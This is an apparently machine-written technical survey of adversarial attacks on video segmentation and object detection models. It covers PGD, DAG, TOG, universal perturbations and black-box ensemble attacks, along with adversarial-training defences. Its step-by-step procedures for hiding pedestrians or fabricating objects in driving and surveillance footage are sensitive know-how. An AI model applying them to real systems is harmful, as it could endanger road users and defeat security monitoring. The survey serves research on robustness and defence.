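# Adversarial attacks on video segmentation and object detection, including attacks on chosen frames

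## Video perception models and what an attacker can change

A video perception model turns camera footage into information that other software can act on. For example, it may identify which pixels show road, locate pedestrians and track each one from frame to frame. Vehicles, robots and surveillance systems run such models. An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to the pixels so that the model's output is wrong, while a person watching the same footage would notice little or nothing. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) call the altered input an adversarial example, meaning an input that an attacker designs to make a model err.

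Research on adversarial attacks began with still images, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Unlike image models, many video models compute their output for one frame partly from earlier frames. A change to frame 10 may therefore alter the output on frame 14, even though the attacker didn't change frame 14 itself, or it may spoil only the output on frame 10. A question throughout this subject is which frames' predictions change when an attacker alters some of the frames, and why.

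### What the models produce

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. It does not separate individual objects, so two pedestrians who overlap form a single patch of "person". *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) set this task for a collection of street scenes that researchers still use to test driving models. A Cityscapes frame measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, so the model assigns it about 2.1 million labels.

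An object detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An attacker can remove a box, move it, change its class or add one where there is no object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, argue that detectors tend to be more vulnerable than image classifiers because they must predict location as well as class. This is plausible, but they present it as an argument rather than a measured result.

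A detector treats the same pedestrian in frames 10 and 11 as two unrelated boxes, and a tracker links them. The tracker estimates where each known object should appear next, matches the new boxes to those estimates and gives each object a track, which is a sequence of boxes under one identity number. Most trackers wait several frames before they drop an object, so a single missing box does not necessarily end a track.

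Video object segmentation outlines one marked object in every frame. In the standard version, which *The 2017 DAVIS Challenge on Video Object Segmentation* (2017) made into a competition, the algorithm receives the object's mask (its exact outline, filled in) on the first frame and must produce the masks for the rest. Newer models also accept a click, a box or a phrase. The user can mark any kind of object, so the model has only the first frame to determine what to follow.

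### Three ways to treat earlier frames

The simplest design runs an image model on each frame separately and carries no information from one frame to the next. Altering frame 10, however heavily, therefore cannot change the output on frame 14.

Neighbouring frames look much alike, so running a large network on all of them wastes computation. A feature-reusing model runs the expensive part only on key frames, such as every fifth frame, and keeps the resulting features, which are grids of numbers that encode what the network has extracted at each place in the image. For the frames in between, a smaller component shifts those features along with the estimated motion and derives the output from them. Damage to a key frame's features can therefore last until the next key frame replaces them. Recurrent networks, which pass a running summary from each frame to the next, have a similar weakness.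 In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) altered only the first eight frames of clips that a recurrent network was labelling by activity, and the network then mislabelled the clean frames that followed. In one of their four examples, the network labelled the last four frames correctly, so the effect can fade.

The third design stores features from earlier frames in a memory bank. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) describes two stages shared by the video object segmentation models XMem, Cutie, SAM 2 and SAM 3. During initialisation, the model combines the features of the first frame with the marked object's mask and stores the result for the rest of the video. During propagation, it matches each new frame against the bank, predicts a mask, and stores new features built partly from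 that prediction, so an error in one mask can cause errors in later ones. However, the entry from the first frame stays in the bank, and the model may find the object again if the attack has left that entry intact.

### The perturbation and its budget

A perturbation, written $\delta$, is the change that the attacker adds to the pixels of a frame. Digital images usually store three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the most that any one of these values may change. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any value. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Shen and colleagues allow 10/255.

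The cap applies to each value but doesn't limit how many values change, so an attacker may alter all 6.3 million values of a Cityscapes frame at once. Researchers use the budget as a rough stand-in for invisibility. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues list other ways to keep a change inconspicuous, such as slight rotations and shifts of the image, in *The Attack Generator*, a taxonomy of attacks on driving perception. They also warn that a real attacker doesn't have to respect a norm limit.

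Random noise within a budget this small seldom does much harm. The attacker needs to know in which direction to push each value, and the gradient supplies that. A model's loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from a given label; the gradient states, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, turns this into a procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one update as

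$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\big(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{i}, y))\big),$$

where $x^i$ is the frame after $i$ updates, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The attack proceeds as follows.

1. Start from the clean frame, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model and compute the loss against the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
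4. Move each value by $\alpha$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
5. Project, which is the $\Pi$ in the formula: pull back every value that has left the budget or the range from 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2 until the prediction changes or the attacker runs out of time.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. In this example, the random start puts it at 125, where the gradient is +0.003. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the value moves to 127. At the next update the gradient is positive again and the value moves to 129, which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126. A red value that begins at 252 can rise only to 255, the image format's maximum, although the budget would permit 260. The attack updates every value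 in the frame this way at the same time.

That version is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss on the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong output. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the label they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss on that label. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, amounts to a single update with a step as large as the budget.

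In segmentation, the loss is an average over pixels, and the attacker chooses which pixels to include. Averaging over only one pedestrian's pixels optimizes the whole perturbation to change the predictions for that pedestrian, rather than for the sky, road and buildings as well. The perturbation can still alter pixels anywhere in the image.

To test how well PGD finds the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images (MNIST digits and CIFAR10), so the conjecture may not hold for a video model with a memory bank. If PGD fails against such a model, a better attack may still exist.

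### The attacker's choices

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides standard terms for these in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. Almost all attacks in this subject are what NIST (2025) calls evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input of a trained model. Poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, are a separate category. An evasion attack on video involves six choices.

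- Knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, so PGD applies directly. A black-box attacker has neither, and can either query the model and adjust the perturbation to its answers, or compute a perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer. NIST reports that recent query methods evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Assion and colleagues grade black-box access further by what the attacker gets back: probabilities, bare labels, a limited number of answers, or nothing at all.
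- Access to the input. The attacker may edit a stored file, tamper with a live stream between camera and model, or place an object in the physical scene. In a physical scene, distance, angle and light all distort the perturbation before it reaches the model.
- Perturbed frames. NIST divides attacks on video classifiers into sparse ones, which alter a few frames, and dense ones, which alter them all.
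- Chosen frames. The attacker may want wrong output throughout the video, or only at the moment when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.
- Wanted output. An untargeted attack accepts any error. Among targeted attacks, Assion and colleagues distinguish a static target, such as the same empty street for every input, from a dynamic one, which removes all pedestrians and leaves the rest of the prediction as it was. They add a "confusing" target that changes an object's size or position, so that a pedestrian seems farther away.
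- Time of computation. An attacker with a stored file can run hundreds of updates and make use of frames that come late in the video. At 30 frames per second a live attacker has 33 milliseconds per frame and no access to the future. The usual way round this is a universal perturbation, computed in advance and added unchanged to whatever arrives.

These choices constrain one another. A roadside poster perturbs every frame in which it is visible, so the attacker cannot leave any of those frames unaltered. A live attacker who wants to change frame 14 must act on frame 14 or earlier.

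NIST's sparse and dense categories describe only which frames the attacker alters. This is enough for the classifiers NIST considers, because they assign one label to the whole clip. Segmentation, detection and tracking models give an output for every frame, so the frames with altered pixels and the frames with altered predictions need separate names.

### Perturbed frames and chosen frames

Let a video have frames $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $f_t(x)$ be the model's prediction on frame $t$, which may depend on other frames too. Call the set of perturbed frames $S$ and the set of chosen frames $K$. A targeted attack, with the wanted outputs $y^*_k$, then solves

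$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{k \in K} L\big(f_k(x+\delta),\, y^*_k\big)$$

under these conditions:

$$\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } t \in S, \qquad \delta_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t \notin S, \qquad f_t(x+\delta) = f_t(x) \ \text{ for } t \notin K.$$

The last condition requires predictions on frames outside $K$ to stay unchanged. Taken literally, this means that not even one pixel in those frames can change its label, which is stricter than any attacker needs. A practical attack would instead add a penalty to the sum, $\lambda \sum_{t \notin K} D(f_t(x+\delta), f_t(x))$, where $D$ measures the difference between two predictions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

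| Attack | Perturbed frames $S$ | Chosen frames $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| One frame attacked as a still image | $\{k\}$ | $\{k\}$ |
| First-frame attack | $\{1\}$ | $\{2, \dots, T\}$ |
| Universal perturbation on a whole video | $\{1, \dots, T\}$ | $\{1, \dots, T\}$ |
| Earlier frames altered to change a later one | some frames before $k$ | $\{k\}$ |

If a model runs on each frame separately, each frame can be attacked as a single image. The gradient of the loss on frame 14 with respect to the pixels of frame 10 is exactly zero, so PGD has no gradient to use there, and $S$ must contain every frame of $K$. If $S$ contains no other frames, the condition on the remaining frames is met automatically. If a model carries features forward, an attacker can change the output on frame 14 by perturbing frame 10, but this can also change the outputs on frames 11 to 13, which the attacker must prevent. The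 case in the last row of the table is the most difficult because the perturbed frames themselves must still produce their normal output.

The published work closest to this notation is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026), which studies models that compare two satellite images of the same place, taken at different times, and report which land changed and from what to what. The paper specifies the images an attacker can alter separately from the output the attack seeks to damage, and tests one date or both for each. Across six models and four datasets, perturbing one image could corrupt the prediction for the other date. Perturbations computed on one model worked much less well on another. Each input has only two images, and the attacks are untargeted, with no term that protects the output outside the chosen date. Still, the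 experiments show directly that $S$ and $K$ can differ.

### Scores, and what they miss

Most scores for masks start from intersection over union. For one class, count the pixels that the model labels correctly as that class (true positives, $TP$), those it wrongly assigns to the class ($FP$) and those it misses ($FN$). Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

Averaging this ratio over the classes gives mIoU. In video object segmentation, the same ratio for the marked object is called $\mathcal{J}$, and a second score, $\mathcal{F}$, measures boundary accuracy. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted contour that lies on the true one, and recall $R$ is the share of the true contour that the prediction recovers. *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation with Distractor-Aware Online Adaptation* (2018) gives the usual formula, $\mathcal{F} = 2PR/(P+R)$. The mean of $\mathcal{J}$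 and $\mathcal{F}$ is J&F, which papers report on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

Detection needs a different score because a detector returns a list of boxes. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box of the same class exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the confidence required to keep a box raises recall and tends to reduce precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes. Cityscapes applies a version of this score to the masks of individual objects. *Instance Segmentation by Jointly Optimizing Spatial Embeddings and Clustering Bandwidth* (2019) also reports the variants that count only objects within 100 or 50 metres, which is sensible when the concern is a collision.

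Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted, so it depends on what counts as an attempt and as a success. Wei and colleagues call it the fooling ratio and count a success when a whole video gets the wrong activity label. They reached 59.7% by perturbing one frame out of 40. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reports 99.5 to 100%, also with one perturbed frame, on an activity classifier called I3D. The gap between these figures is weak evidence of progress, since the networks differ and the later attack moves pixels in addition to adding noise. Wei and colleagues also set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and its mean size rose from 0.07 to 1.93 as they cut the number of perturbed frames from 40 to one.

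Averages such as mIoU, J&F and mAP can hide errors that matter for safety, such as a car's failure to detect the one person in front of it. Suppose an attack on a Cityscapes frame relabels a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall as road and changes nothing else. The pedestrian covers 4,000 of the frame's 2,097,152 pixels, or 0.19%. Cityscapes computes IoU over the whole test set. If the true and predicted "person" pixels in the set together cover 10 million pixels, the attack lowers the IoU for "person" by 0.04 percentage points and the mIoU over 19 classes by about 0.002 points, too little to show in rounded scores.

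The Cityscapes paper notes that IoU favours objects that cover a large area. It proposes a variant, iIoU, that weights each pixel by the average size of objects in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. If the average pedestrian covers 16,000 pixels, each pixel of a 4,000-pixel pedestrian counts four times. This corrects for size, but one pedestrian in one frame still has little effect on a score computed over the whole test set.

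Averaging over time dilutes the measured effect of an attack in the same way. If a model scores a J&F of 90 on every frame of a 100-frame video, an attack that wipes out the mask on one frame lowers the mean to 89.1. Wiping out the masks on the last 50 frames lowers it to 45, and so does wiping out every second mask, although the object disappears for good in the first case and flickers in the second. Shen and colleagues introduced three measures to address this. They consider only frames on which the unattacked model scored above 0.3, and call a frame collapsed if its score falls by at least half. Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame as a fraction of those frames, and coverage is the share of them that collapse. Delayed coverage is the same share for an attack that starts partway through the video, counted only from the frame where it starts. The two attacks that lower the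 mean to 45 both have a coverage of 0.5, but the first has a latency of 0.51 and the second has a latency of 0.01 if the flicker begins on the first frame.

All three measures suit an attacker who wants to break as much of the video as possible, as soon as possible. An attacker who targets one chosen frame also wants low coverage, so judging that attack requires measuring both how often the wanted output appears on the frames in $K$ and how much the predictions change on all the others.

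## 2017: attacks on segmentation and detection in single images

The methods for attacking a video model frame by frame date from 2017, when researchers extended attacks on image classifiers to segmentation and detection. A classifier gives each image one label, whereas a segmentation model labels every pixel, basing each label on a wide area around that pixel. These areas overlap, so a change that makes one pixel's label wrong can reinforce a neighbouring pixel's correct label. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues argue that this probably leaves an attacker with fewer workable perturbations than against a classifier.

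The attacker also has to decide how to treat pixels that are already misclassified. Continuing to attack them gains nothing and can undo progress on other pixels, but if the attack ignores them, some return to the correct label.

### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats the two tasks as one problem, since both classify many targets in the same image. The targets are pixels in segmentation and proposals in detection. Proposals are the candidate boxes that a two-stage detector generates and then classifies. The paper's algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), looks for one perturbation that makes the model misclassify all the targets.

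1. List the targets $t_1, \dots, t_N$ and their correct labels $l_n$.
2. Give each target a wrong label $l'_n$. DAG shuffles the list of classes once per image so that no class keeps its place. Every dog pixel in an image therefore gets the same wrong label, such as "train".
3. Run the model and find the active targets, meaning those it still labels correctly.
4. For the active targets only, compute the gradient that raises the score of the wrong label and lowers the score of the correct one.
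5. Scale this gradient so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
6. Return to step 3 until no active targets remain, or after 200 updates for segmentation and 150 for detection.

With $f_c(X, t_n)$ as the model's score for class $c$ on target $t_n$, the loss that DAG minimises is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \big].$$

Suppose a dog pixel starts with a score of 9 for "dog" and 2 for "train", which adds 7 to the loss. After some updates, the scores are 5 for "dog", 4 for "train" and 5.2 for "cow". The model now labels the pixel "cow", so DAG drops it from the active set even though it never became "train". If the pixel later reverts to "dog", step 3 returns it to the active set. DAG uses wrong labels such as "train" to give the gradient a direction, but any misclassification counts as success, so the attack is untargeted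 in effect.

Unlike projected gradient descent (PGD), DAG sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, which grows until the attack succeeds or reaches its maximum number of updates. In practice the perturbation stays small because the attack usually stops early, after 32 to 54 updates on average depending on the network. Each update changes a pixel value by at most 0.5, so 54 updates can change it by at most 27. Typical changes were far smaller, and Xie and colleagues report root-mean-square values equivalent to less than one intensity level out of 255.

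Detection needs an extra step because the detector may propose different boxes once the image is perturbed, and classify those correctly. An image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes, of which the detector examines only a few hundred. DAG therefore attacks a much denser set. Detectors normally discard a proposal that overlaps too much with a better one, and raising the permitted overlap from an IoU of 0.7 to 0.9 increases the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. DAG keeps those that overlap a real object and for which the detector assigns some confidence to that object's class. Almost any box the detector might propose later is then within a few pixels of one already attacked. In the experiments, the detector's score fell as the set grew denser, which supports this reasoning.

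The tests used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. FCN is an early segmentation network, and Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. The name in brackets is the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Designers usually take the backbone from an image classifier.

| Model | Score | Clean images | With DAG | With the perturbation shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
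| FCN (AlexNet) | mIoU | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN (VGG-16) | mIoU | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| Faster R-CNN (ZFNet) | mAP | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | mAP | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |

The last column is a control in which Xie and colleagues randomly rearranged the rows and columns of each perturbation. This kept the size of the changes but destroyed their pattern. The scores stayed close to those for unmodified images, so the damage comes from the pattern.

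Transfer depended heavily on how similar the two networks were. Perturbations computed on the ZFNet detector cut the mAP of a second ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.07 to 22.15, but cut that of the VGG-16 detector only from 69.14 to 66.01. Perturbations from the VGG-16 version of FCN reduced the score of another VGG-16 segmentation network, DeepLab, from 70.72 to 45.16, but the score of a DeepLab with a ResNet-101 backbone fell only from 76.11 to 73.98. A shared backbone also helped perturbations transfer between tasks. Those computed for segmentation with VGG-16 lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP from 68.88 to 56.33.

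Xie and colleagues also added together perturbations from four networks. The sum still worked against each of the four, which suggests that the individual patterns interfere little with one another. It was less effective against R-FCN with ResNet-101, a detector not used to make the perturbations, where it reduced the mAP by only about a fifth, from 80.20 to 64.52. That test covered only 110 images.

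### Choosing the whole label map

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that hides every pedestrian and leaves the rest of the label map unchanged. The target output is chosen to be believable across the entire image, because an operator or a plausibility check may catch an obvious fault, such as a dog labelled as a train.

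The attacker builds the target map from the network's prediction on the clean image, so the true labels are not needed. Each pixel predicted as "person" takes the label of the nearest pixel outside that class, and all other pixels keep their predicted labels. For a pedestrian on a pavement in front of a building, the feet become pavement and the shoulders become building. The attack then lowers the loss on this map with targeted, PGD-style updates, each changing a pixel value by one intensity level.

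The attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others on Cityscapes frames reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels, with a budget of about 10/255 and roughly a dozen updates. The attacked model was a version of FCN with an IoU of 55.5%, which was modest even then. Fischer and colleagues also removed the perturbation everywhere except on the pedestrians. The attack could still hide most person pixels, but at small budgets it hid fewer than the full perturbation did. The surrounding pixels therefore contribute to the attack, as expected when each label depends on a wide area.

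Metzen and the same three colleagues call this a dynamic target. They add a static target for fixed cameras, where the attacker makes the network repeat on every later frame the prediction it made at time $t_0$. In their example, a surveillance camera's network keeps predicting an empty jewellery shop during a burglary. If the network processes each frame separately, the attacker must perturb every frame until the burglary ends.

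Two changes to the loss made these attacks work better. In the first, Metzen and colleagues gave pedestrian pixels a weight $\omega$ and all other pixels $1-\omega$. Pedestrians fill a small part of most images, so an unweighted average over pixels rewards the attack mainly for preserving the background. Without the weighting, the attack hid 41% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background. With $\omega = 0.9999$, which makes one pedestrian pixel count as much as 9,999 background pixels, it hid 92% and preserved 86%.

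The second change concerns pixels that already have the wanted label. With the usual loss, the attack keeps raising the network's confidence on these pixels, at the expense of pixels that don't have the wanted label yet. Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives it the wanted label with more than 75% confidence. This leaves a margin that DAG lacks, because DAG drops a pixel as soon as the network mislabels it in any way.

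Most of their experiments use universal perturbations. At each update, they average the gradient over up to 2,975 training images and use the result to adjust one shared perturbation. To hide pedestrians, they repeat a tile of 512 by 512 pixels across the image, which leaves fewer values to fit and helps the perturbation work on new images. The following results are for Cityscapes images that were not used to compute the perturbation. The network was again FCN, this time with an IoU of 64.8%.

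| Budget (out of 255) | Static target: pixels with the wanted label | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The static figures for small budgets overstate the attack's success. Most Cityscapes frames have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so a clean prediction would already match part of any target scene. The result at a budget of 10 is convincing because the target map came from a different street.

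Even when 86% of the background is preserved, a frame of 1024 by 512 pixels has roughly 70,000 wrong labels out of about 524,000. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely would probably become suspicious. Perturbations fitted to each image separately came close to achieving both aims at once, so an attacker who needs a clean result on a particular frame has good reason to compute a perturbation for that frame.

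The universal perturbations also worked well on CamVid, a similar dataset of street scenes, where they hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. They transferred only partly to PSPNet, a stronger segmentation model. The static perturbation cut the IoU between PSPNet's output and the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the attacker's target map was only 9.5%, so the output was mostly wrong but did not show the chosen scene.

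### Vanishing, fabricated and mislabelled objects

DAG makes a detector's boxes wrong without controlling which kind of error they contain. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a family of attacks called TOG, for targeted objectness gradient, with a separate attack for each kind of error, such as those that would make a car overlook a pedestrian or brake for one who isn't there.

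A detector scores a large number of candidate boxes. Each candidate has an objectness score (the estimated probability that it contains any object at all), a position and a set of class probabilities. The training loss has a part for each:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{bbox}} + L_{\text{class}}.$$

In TOG, the attacker chooses which parts to use and what to present as the correct answer. Let $L_{\text{obj}}(x, \varnothing)$ be the objectness loss for image $x$ if the correct answer were "no objects".

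- The vanishing attack lowers $L_{\text{obj}}(x, \varnothing)$. Objectness falls for every candidate, and the detector discards them all.
- The fabrication attack raises the same quantity. Candidates on empty road or sky become confident enough to survive, and the detector reports many false boxes.
- The mislabelling attack keeps the detected boxes and substitutes a new class, for example "umbrella" for every stop sign. It then lowers the whole loss on this altered answer, so the positions and the other objects should remain as they were.

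All three use PGD-style updates within a budget of about 8/255. Chow and colleagues tested them on two one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 and SSD, and on Faster R-CNN. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes together, without separate proposals, so DAG cannot attack them directly. For mislabelling, the table shows the version that targets the class to which the detector gives the lowest probability for each object.

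| Detector | Clean mAP | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 2.80 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 1.44 |

The mAP is close to zero in every column, so the number of boxes is needed to distinguish an empty output from one full of nonexistent objects. The vanishing attack lowered this number at every confidence threshold, the fabrication attack raised it sharply, and the mislabelling attack left it almost unchanged. Chow and colleagues also define a success rate for each attack. The mislabelling attack gave nearly all objects a wrong class, but it gave fewer than 80% of them the attacker's target, the least likely class. The test for fabrication is lenient, since an image counts as a success if the detector reports even one more box than before.

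On Faster R-CNN, the untargeted version of TOG reduced the mAP to 2.64 in 1.68 seconds per image, while DAG reduced it to 3.56 in 7.99 seconds but with much fainter perturbations. Speed matters more for video, and the quickest TOG attack took 0.36 seconds per image, about eleven times as long as a live attacker has for each frame at 30 frames per second.

Resizing is another practical obstacle, because many systems scale camera frames before detection. TOG perturbations computed for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels reduced mAP to 0.56 at that size, but only to 25.26 after the images were resized to 352 by 352. Resizing weakened DAG more. Scaling its perturbed images from 600 to 500 pixels a side raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 2.84 to 46.58.

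### Attacking a model without its weights

DAG and TOG need the victim's gradients, so a black-box attacker can use them only by transferring perturbations from a substitute model. A shared backbone helped transfer in the DAG experiments, but Chow and colleagues found transfer unreliable even between models with the same backbone. Faster R-CNN and both versions of SSD in their tests used VGG-16, yet perturbations from Faster R-CNN lowered the smaller SSD's score only from 76.11 to 75.80. Perturbations from the larger SSD cut Faster R-CNN's score from 67.37 to 35.98.

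Cai, Tan and Asif, in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, attack several substitutes at once and then use a few queries to adapt the perturbation to the victim. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the substitutes' losses, $\sum_i \alpha_i L_i$. Equal weights work badly for detectors because their losses have very different scales. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so YOLOv3 dominated the gradient. Cai and colleagues therefore set

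$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N L_i}.$$

With two substitutes whose losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each model then contributes 30.5 to the sum. This balancing needs no access to the victim. The second stage does:

1. Compute a perturbation with the balanced weights and try it on the victim.
2. If it fails, raise or lower one substitute's weight, recompute the perturbation and query the victim again.
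3. Keep the weight that gives the lowest loss on the victim's output, and move on to the next substitute.

The attacker never sees the victim's gradients, but the procedure does require an output detailed enough to calculate a loss.

For detection, Cai and colleagues tried to make detectors label one object as a class absent from the image. They used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as substitutes and attacked five other detectors. They limited the perturbation to 10/255 and used at most five queries. With equal weights and no queries, the attack succeeded on 10% of images on average. Balancing the weights raised this to 28%, and adding queries raised it to 49%. An earlier attack by some of the same researchers, based on which objects tend to appear together, averaged 27% with the same number of queries. The newer attack succeeded least often against DETR, a transformer-based detector, at 29%. Adding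 three more substitutes raised the success rate against DETR to 53% and the average to 68%.

The segmentation attacks on Cityscapes used a perturbation budget of 8/255 against PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone. The victim models' clean mIoU was between 77 and 79. An untargeted attack with six substitute models reduced it to 3.6–4.9 without any queries and to 0.9–1.6 after 20. The targeted attack tried to relabel the largest region in the image, often the road, as an unlikely class. With five substitutes and no queries, it changed about 52% of the region's pixels on the ResNet-50 victims, but only 24% and 16% on the ResNet-101 victims, probably because all the substitutes had ResNet-50 backbones. After 20 queries, it changed 89–93% on the ResNet-50 victims and 69–70% on the ResNet-101 victims.

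The search needs only 20 queries for one image, but the weights depend on both the image and the victim model. Repeating the search for every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video would take 600 queries for each second of footage.

Cai and colleagues also tried to fool a detector and a segmentation model with the same perturbation. Perturbations computed only on detectors barely affected the segmentation model, and those computed only on segmentation models failed against the detector. When the substitute models included both kinds, the attack succeeded 60 to 70% of the time on each task at a budget of 10/255, and more than 80% of the time at 20/255. Checking a detector against a segmentation model therefore gives some protection from an attack aimed at only one of them, but much less if the attacker anticipates the check.

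### Stronger attacks and the models trained to resist them

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the perturbed images. It is hard to judge whether this works, because a weak attack makes any model look robust.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, argue that ordinary PGD is a weak attack on segmentation. Pixels that the model already gets wrong have the largest losses, so they dominate the gradient, and the attack spends much of its effort making wrong labels more wrong. Ignoring those pixels does not work well either, since some revert to the correct label within a few updates. SegPGD changes their weight as the attack proceeds. With $P^T$ for the correctly labelled pixels, $P^F$ for the wrongly labelled ones and $L_j$ for the loss on pixel $j$, it uses

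$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW} \sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW} \sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width, $t$ is the current update and $T$ the total number. In an attack of 100 updates, the first considers only correctly labelled pixels. By update 51 a correct pixel counts three times as much as a wrong one, and by the last the two count almost equally. The attack first gathers new errors and then holds on to them.

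Gu and colleagues applied SegPGD to a PSPNet that earlier researchers had trained adversarially on Cityscapes. After 100 attack steps, the model's mIoU was close to zero. They then used SegPGD in adversarial training, perturbing half the images in each batch, and reported more robust models.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, doubted these and similar claims, partly because the supposedly robust models were nearly as accurate on clean images as ordinary ones, whereas robust image classifiers are usually less accurate. They ran ten attack configurations, including two versions of DAG, on 22 adversarially trained models with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and kept the most damaging result for each image. They had to train the SegPGD models themselves, using the original code, because the original weights were not public.

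Every model trained on half-clean, half-perturbed batches fell to nearly zero on every score. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, with mIoU calculated per image and then averaged. DDC-AT is an earlier method of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | DAG alone | All ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.18 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT, half perturbed images | 49.63 | 20.80 | 0.02 |
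| SegPGD, half perturbed images | 45.91 | 9.31 | 0.00 |
| SegPGD, perturbed images only | 32.68 | 32.80 | 21.82 |

DAG still defeats an ordinary model but has no effect on the one in the last row. One likely reason is that DAG doesn't optimise within a fixed budget, so Halmosi and colleagues had to shrink its larger perturbations afterwards. Testing these defences with DAG alone would have made DDC-AT look much more robust than it is. The model in the last row is somewhat robust, but its clean score is more than a third lower than the ordinary model's. Its score of 21.82 under attack is also an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it further.

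The best models in the comparison came from Croce and colleagues, who started from a backbone that was already robust and trained only on perturbed images. These models kept almost all of their clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC. Under attack, the mIoU of the smaller of the two fell from 72.09 to 32.79 when Halmosi and colleagues pooled each class over the whole dataset, as most papers do. It fell from 42.29 to 7.31 when they averaged over images and left out the background. In the predicted masks, the attacks erased small birds completely but left much of a large bird's outline, a difference that was not visible in the pooled score.

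## 2018 to 2025: the first attacks designed for video

Attacking a video as a series of separate images is slow. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, measured 9.3 seconds per image for Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the 2017 attack on detectors that classify proposals. At that speed, perturbing a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would take about 46 minutes.

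Researchers have reduced the computation these attacks need in two ways. Some made perturbations that were quick enough to compute for every frame. Others perturbed only a few frames, and the model's processing spread the effect to the rest.

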